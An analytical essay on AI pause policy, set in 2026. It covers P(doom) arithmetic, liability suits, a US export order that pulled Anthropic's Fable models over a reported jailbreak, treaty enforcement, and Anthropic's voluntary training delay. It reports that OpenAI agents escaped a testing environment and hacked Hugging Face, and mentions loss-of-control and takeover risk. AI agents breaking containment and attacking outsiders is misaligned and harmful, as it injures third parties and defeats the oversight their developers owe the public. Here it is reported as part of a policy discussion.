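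Ball had already acted on a similar view in 2024, when he opposed SB 1047, a California bill aimed at AI disasters costing more than $500 million. He wasn't convinced that the next models would be that dangerous, but said a model capable of deliberate reasoning would change his mind. OpenAI released one, o1, around the time the governor vetoed the bill, and Ball backed a narrower successor, SB 53, in 2025. According to the transcript from The Cognitive Revolution, he changed his mind because he could now trace each step from a model reasoning about biology to a virus in a lab. He couldn't trace the steps to extinction. Tegmark thinks it is a mistake to wait for such an explanation, since the makers of thalidomide couldn't have explained how it would cause harm either.

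### Does P(doom) decide the policy?

Shapira concluded that the two men's policy recommendations were "totally downstream" of their P(doom)s. If they both moved to 25% or 40%, he said, they would start to propose similar policies.

Tegmark and Ball gave very different estimates, though not of quite the same thing. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI stays unregulated. Ball, asked about AI taking over and killing large numbers of people, said his P(doom) was below 1%, "0.01% or something like that." Shapira repeated this as 0.1%, ten times Ball's figure. According to Labenz, Ball later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he doesn't take the concept seriously.

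P(doom) is only one part of the decision. A pause is worth having if

Δp × L > B + Δt × T

where Δp is the amount by which the pause lowers the probability of extinction, L is the loss from extinction, B is the benefits people forgo, Δt is the amount by which the pause raises the probability of tyranny, and T is the loss from tyranny.

Two hypothetical people both put P(doom) at 25% and set L at 100, T at 50 and B at 1. The first thinks a pause would cut the extinction risk by 10 percentage points and add 2 points of tyranny risk. She favors the pause because its expected benefit is 10 and its expected harm is 2. The second expects some countries to cheat and the enforcers to abuse their power. He thinks the pause would cut the extinction risk by only 2 points and add 10 points of tyranny risk, so he opposes it, with an expected benefit of 2 and an expected harm of 6. If he expected no added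 tyranny risk, the harm would fall to 1 and he would favor the pause too.

Shapira's argument is stronger when P(doom) is very low. A pause can't remove more risk than exists, so at 0.01% the left side of this example is at most 0.01, far below the benefits lost. At 0.1% it is at most 0.1, which is still too little. A high P(doom) doesn't settle the question in the same way, because the pause might not work. Shapira doubts that anything realistic would lower his P(doom) from 50% to below 30%, so he can expect a pause to reduce it by about 20 percentage points at most.

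Tegmark and Ball disagreed about several of the other terms. Ball doubted that countries would cooperate on a ban, and without cooperation Δp would be small. Tegmark expected China to stop its own companies from building superintelligence, because the Communist Party wouldn't tolerate something that could overthrow it. Ball thought licensing would raise the risk of tyranny, while Tegmark's closing argument implies that restraint would lower it, making Δt negative. Ball also expected a large B. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that labs recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Delay would therefore cost the labs money, but B should also count what everyone else loses by waiting.

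Other people in these debates also fit Shapira's theory badly. Lumpenspace thinks there is about a 30% chance that no biological humans will remain, but he opposes restraint because he doesn't count that as a loss. Labenz signed the institute's statement and can't get his P(doom) below 1%, yet he says he would only "hold my nose" and accept an FDA for AI.

Ball's change of mind about California is better evidence for Shapira, because thinking a pandemic was more likely helped persuade Ball to support a law. But his views about government determined what kind of law he wanted. He chose SB 53, which mainly requires companies to disclose information, and still opposed a licensing system.

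### Harm before release

Ball was confident partly because he had a "sneaking suspicion" that no leading lab would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. He expected the lab to call Washington instead. Tegmark replied that a company might not know it had such a model, and that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had openly discussed the possibility of catastrophe while continuing to build AI.

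Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI harmed an outsider without releasing anything, so neither caution about releases nor the light requirement Tegmark proposed, which would apply before launch, could have prevented the harm. To do so, an approval rule would have had to cover testing or training. The break-in is also a problem for Ball's second objection, because he wanted researchers to study dangerous systems in a constrained setting, and OpenAI's testing environment failed to contain the agents.

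A lawsuit is now testing his preferred remedy. On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny reports that the suit relies on a state law, in force since January, that stops a developer from defending itself by arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm." The suit also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If that is true, the company saw a danger and carried on, which counts against relying on labs to restrain themselves. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit."

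California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit against OpenAI on November 16. Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of testing experimental technology without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. OpenAI responded that it was working on the problem and that every major AI lab faces it, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

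Conditions for liability are good here because the victim survived, the defendant has money, and the law has ruled out an obvious excuse. If OpenAI loses, other labs will have a reason to contain their agents better, much as Hanson hoped developers would become more careful after near misses. But lawsuits depend on somebody finding out what happened. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes a May 2026 incident that OpenAI did not report to European regulators, involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The California suit also came four months after the break-in, and a ruling could take years. That delay is tolerable after a hack, but less so if the next failure could be much worse.

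Ball has moved some way toward this concern. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a policy team, which gives him a stake in how governments treat the company. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said that labs will increasingly make their most important decisions, including those about self-improving AI, before any public release. Rules that apply only at release would miss them. He favors having independent organizations check how labs govern themselves. A reader commenting on Hyperdimensional's *What if the hardest disagreements around frontier AI are not technical* noted that auditing a lab against a framework it wrote itself is circular.

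He still opposes licensing as Washington practices it. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. But he is now interested in letting labs coordinate a slowdown. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk prosecution as a cartel, so the Federal Trade Commission could announce in advance that it wouldn't act against a narrow safety agreement. A libertarian could easily accept that, since the government would forbid less and the agreement would bind only the labs that chose to join.

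## Government force in practice: the Claude Fable withdrawal and treaty enforcement

Shapira wants governments to compel the labs rather than leave the choice to them, and in June 2026 the US government did compel one.

### The June order

On the evening of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two of its models. Fable 5 was its newest public model, and Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, available to fewer customers. Lutnick told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive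 to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

Lutnick relied on export controls, which the government was not known to have used against a particular frontier model before. The Harvard Law Review noted that lawyers haven't settled whether a model's reply to a foreigner is an export.

He gave no reason for the restriction. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards) that might help hackers. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, the information came from an Amazon researcher through Amazon's chief executive. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down, said that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other companies' models could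 do the same.

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again. He said Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

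On June 16, while both models were still off, Shapira called the process a "clown show" carried out for bad motives, with no thought for China or a treaty, and complained that officials kept changing their justification. He was still happy with the result, because he thought the order had greatly widened the Overton window, the range of policies that people treat as possible, and that technology companies could no longer believe they were untouchable.

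But the order was close to the reverse of the pause he wants. Shapira would keep every existing model, Fable included, and stop work on more capable ones, whereas Lutnick took away an existing model and left Anthropic free to train its successor. The license requirement applied to exports, reexports and transfers within the country, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and Anthropic described it only as a limit on access. As a side effect, the order may have slowed research a little, since foreign employees lost the use of the company's best model.

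The episode therefore supports only part of Shapira's conclusion. It shows that an American official can take a model off the market in an evening. Customers notice at once when a product disappears, but they can't see whether a company has stopped a training run, so a government that wanted to stop training would need to send inspectors as well as a letter.

### Arbitrary power as a precedent

Narayanan agreed that the industry had been "a little bit delusional" to expect governments to leave it alone, but he objected to how this government had acted. He called such unstructured regulation "a little bit of a small tyranny" and said it looked selective and almost vengeful. Much of the public justification came from anonymous leaks, and he doubted that anyone would repeat those stories under questioning in Congress.

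Shapira didn't defend the process. He called Trump's administration undisciplined, said it was probably time for a new one, and said he would "take the win" in the meantime. His reply addresses the complaint as it applies to Trump, but Narayanan's complaint also applies to the power itself, which the next president will inherit.

One libertarian objection to such power comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that a government should act only under rules it has announced in advance, so that people can foresee when it will use force against them. Anthropic could not have foreseen Lutnick's letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Four days before the letter, Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argued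 that Trump's new executive order on AI also relied on broad discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking.

A libertarian could legitimately care about the danger that apparently worried officials, because people whose computers get hacked with Fable never agreed to the risk. But the government owed Anthropic evidence and a chance to answer it. Libertarians object to police searching a house without a warrant even when the search turns up stolen goods, because the next house may belong to somebody innocent.

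A libertarian could learn from the order without approving of it. Shapira goes further and welcomes it as a precedent, but a precedent also makes officials more willing to repeat what they did. They may have learned that they can withhold a product until its maker cooperates. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes what followed as a de facto licensing system under a framework that the administration hasn't published. That is closer to the licensing Ball feared would lead to tyranny than to a pause. It could also make a pause harder to get, because a pause would need the industry's cooperation, and Narayanan said people in the industry learn from such episodes to mistrust the government.

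Anthropic described a better approach on the day of the order, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block training too, under a defined procedure that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." Shapira could reply that nobody was offering him a statute in June, and that many people thought the government would never act. That is a reason to be glad the taboo is gone, but a libertarian would still want Congress to replace the power Lutnick used.

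### Would a pause cause a depression?

In warning of a depression, Narayanan assumed that the chips bought with that $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion are useless for anything but AI. He said that if growth between 2027 and 2029 didn't repay the spending, the ten largest companies would lose about 90% of their stock market value. He thought policymakers might once have accepted a pause, but would not now choose a certain depression over a "vague and unspecified claim of disaster."

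Shapira added that the money already spent is gone whatever happens, while the data centers remain. He expects today's models to create trillions of dollars more in value. He also doubted that investors have priced in anything like superintelligence, so he saw no reason for share prices to collapse if it didn't come.

A rough calculation helps show what Shapira's argument requires. If the chips last five years and investors want a 10% annual return, the data centers must earn about $264 billion a year, after paying for power and staff, to repay $1 trillion, and about $396 billion a year to repay $1.5 trillion.

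Data on how much customers pay for a model as it ages would help show whether frozen models could earn that much. If businesses keep finding new uses for a year-old model, Shapira's case is strong. If its sales fall only because a better model has come out, that counts less against him, since a pause would prevent such releases. The harder problem for him is competition, because several companies selling similar models that never improve would probably cut prices until little profit was left. Customers could then get the trillions in value that Shapira expects while investors lost their money.

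The June withdrawal was a small test of how much users would miss the newest model. Shapira hardly missed Fable and said he would be fairly happy even with Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, but Labenz had found Fable notably better for general office work. Anthropic's sales during those weeks would give some idea of which experience was more common, although customers who expected Fable back soon had little reason to cancel.

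Whether investors' losses turn into a depression depends on who bears them. The Nasdaq stock index fell by more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002, yet the American recession of 2001 was mild. The housing crash that began in 2007 did far more damage because banks had borrowed heavily to hold the bad loans. Narayanan's forecast therefore needs evidence about how much of the AI build-out is funded by debt and which lenders are exposed. Shapira's reply is also incomplete, because builders and chipmakers would lose orders during a pause no matter how much existing data centers earned.

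A pause could be worthwhile even if it caused a depression. Suppose it cost a tenth of world output every year for a decade, or very roughly $120 trillion. If all human lives together are worth $80,000 trillion, as in the earlier illustration, a pause would make up for that cost by lowering the risk of extinction by 0.15 percentage points. Shapira thinks a pause could lower the risk by far more. Ball puts P(doom) at about 0.01%, so he would have to say that no pause could lower it that much. Narayanan's objection is strong only if the disaster is as doubtful as he suggests.

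### Airstrikes and countries that never signed

An American pause would not apply to data centers in other countries. In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, Shapira suggested that AI chips should have to "phone home" for permission to keep running, and that the United States and China should each hold one of two keys to a shared off switch. Neither government could use the switch alone, so it would be harder to abuse than the power Lutnick used. But existing models run on the same chips, so turning both keys would shut down the services Shapira wants to keep, unless the system could distinguish training a model from using one.

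Shapira has also had to explain what should happen to a country that refuses to pause AI. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had apparently been briefly in PauseAI's online chat group, and some critics blamed people who warn of extinction. Shapira condemned the attack and offered to debate anyone who thought he had called for violence. John Alioto, an AI engineer, accepted, and they debated in Shapira's *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*.

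They argued mostly about a 2023 article in *Time*, in which Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike." Shapira reads this as the last step in enforcing a treaty. He told another interviewer that summer that countries would first adopt the treaty democratically. If somebody broke it, a force would arrive and ask to close the data center peacefully, then escalate, "up to and including airstrikes," only if the operators refused. He expects that if the major powers signed, nobody would dare to build, so there would be no bombing.

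Shapira thinks Yudkowsky had a good reason to be explicit. Lawmakers might otherwise agree on a token penalty, such as sanctions costing a country $1 billion a year, which a government hoping to get rich from superintelligence would gladly pay.

Alioto pointed out that Yudkowsky made no exception for allies, civilians or countries that had never signed. He read the passage as allowing the United States to bomb Paris over a data center streaming video games. In his view, the fact that the passage contains violence was enough to make it a call for violence, even if the violence would be lawful and justified. He didn't blame Yudkowsky for the attack on Altman's home. He would have accepted the phrase "sufficient enforcement," although he agreed that it could include military action. Shapira couldn't see why describing the same policy more vaguely made it peaceful.

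Yudkowsky's text supports Alioto on the main factual point, because the sentence before the airstrike line is about "a country outside the agreement." Shapira makes the proposal sound narrower than it was by referring to treaty violators. But Alioto's claim that one country could decide on the strike alone isn't in the passage, which doesn't specify who decides.

Shapira's main defense was that any serious law ends in force if people keep defying it. He compared enforcing an AI treaty to a guard shooting someone who is planting a bomb in the Hoover Dam, and to sanctions on a country that kept emitting CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer, despite a worldwide ban. This may reassure people who are comfortable with most laws, but libertarians already regard every law as a threat of force and want to know whether this one is justified.

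The CFC comparison also gives little support to airstrikes. Under the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, members restricted trade with countries that had not joined. A closer precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the UN Security Council condemned the strike.

Shapira partly conceded the objection about consent. He would "somewhat agree" that it was lawless and excessively violent if only the United States and China signed a treaty and then bombed data centers in France or Russia. He said that UN members would have lost their chance to use a veto. Only the five permanent members of the Security Council have a veto, but France and Russia are two of them, so either could block UN approval for a strike on its own territory. The concession therefore leaves him without an obvious way to enforce a pause against some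 of the countries best able to break it.

Shapira would prefer a treaty approved by nearly every government and supported by about 60% of the public in each country. A libertarian wouldn't count even that as consent. On this view, a French engineer doesn't agree to a treaty merely because the French government signs it, and a majority can't give up other people's rights.

The externality argument avoids this problem because it would allow people to defend themselves against a French data center if it really endangered everyone, whether or not France had joined the treaty. Here the libertarian argument permits more force than Shapira was willing to defend.

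It also limits that force. The attackers would have to prove the danger and try milder measures first, and they would be responsible for harm to innocent technicians and neighbors. A strike on a nuclear power would also expose billions of people to a risk of nuclear war that they never agreed to. That risk would itself be an externality, so the attackers would have to show that the strike removed more danger than it added.

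### Anthropic's voluntary delay

A company that slows itself down raises none of these problems. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from that month to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers somebody would need to steal to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

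The delay resembles Shapira's pause more than the June order did, because customers kept their models while the company held back a more capable one. But Amodei (2026) rejects an actual pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that developers can make the risks very small.

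Pausing pretraining for six weeks also delays dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the delay as a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones. The forecasters estimate that continuing this practice while AI took over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks.

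If the externality argument is right, companies will voluntarily hold back too little. Anthropic alone bears the losses from waiting, while the safety benefits go mostly to other people and some of its lost business goes to competitors. A legal requirement would spread the losses across companies. Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model in this way, and Lifland's group estimates that such a rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

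Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests how one company could do more without a law. It would stop its frontier training runs, move researchers to safety and product work, and start again if its rivals didn't follow. A libertarian would have no reason to object, but the plan fails if a single strong rival prefers to take the lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants development paused as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would have it resume only if China seemed determined to go ahead regardless, and then as slowly as the race allowed.
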